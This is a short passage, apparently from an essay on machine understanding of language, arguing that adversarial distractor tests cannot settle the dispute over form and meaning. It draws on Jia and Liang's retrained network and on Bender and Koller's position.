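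No such test can show that machines in general lack understanding, because the next model may pass. Passing wouldn't prove understanding either, since the model might have learned patterns specific to the test, as Jia and Liang's retrained network did. The tests also can't settle the dispute about form and meaning. Bender and Koller could say that even a model that no distractor could mislead had nothing to connect its words with the world, and their critics could say that a model that failed every test hadn't learned enough from its text.
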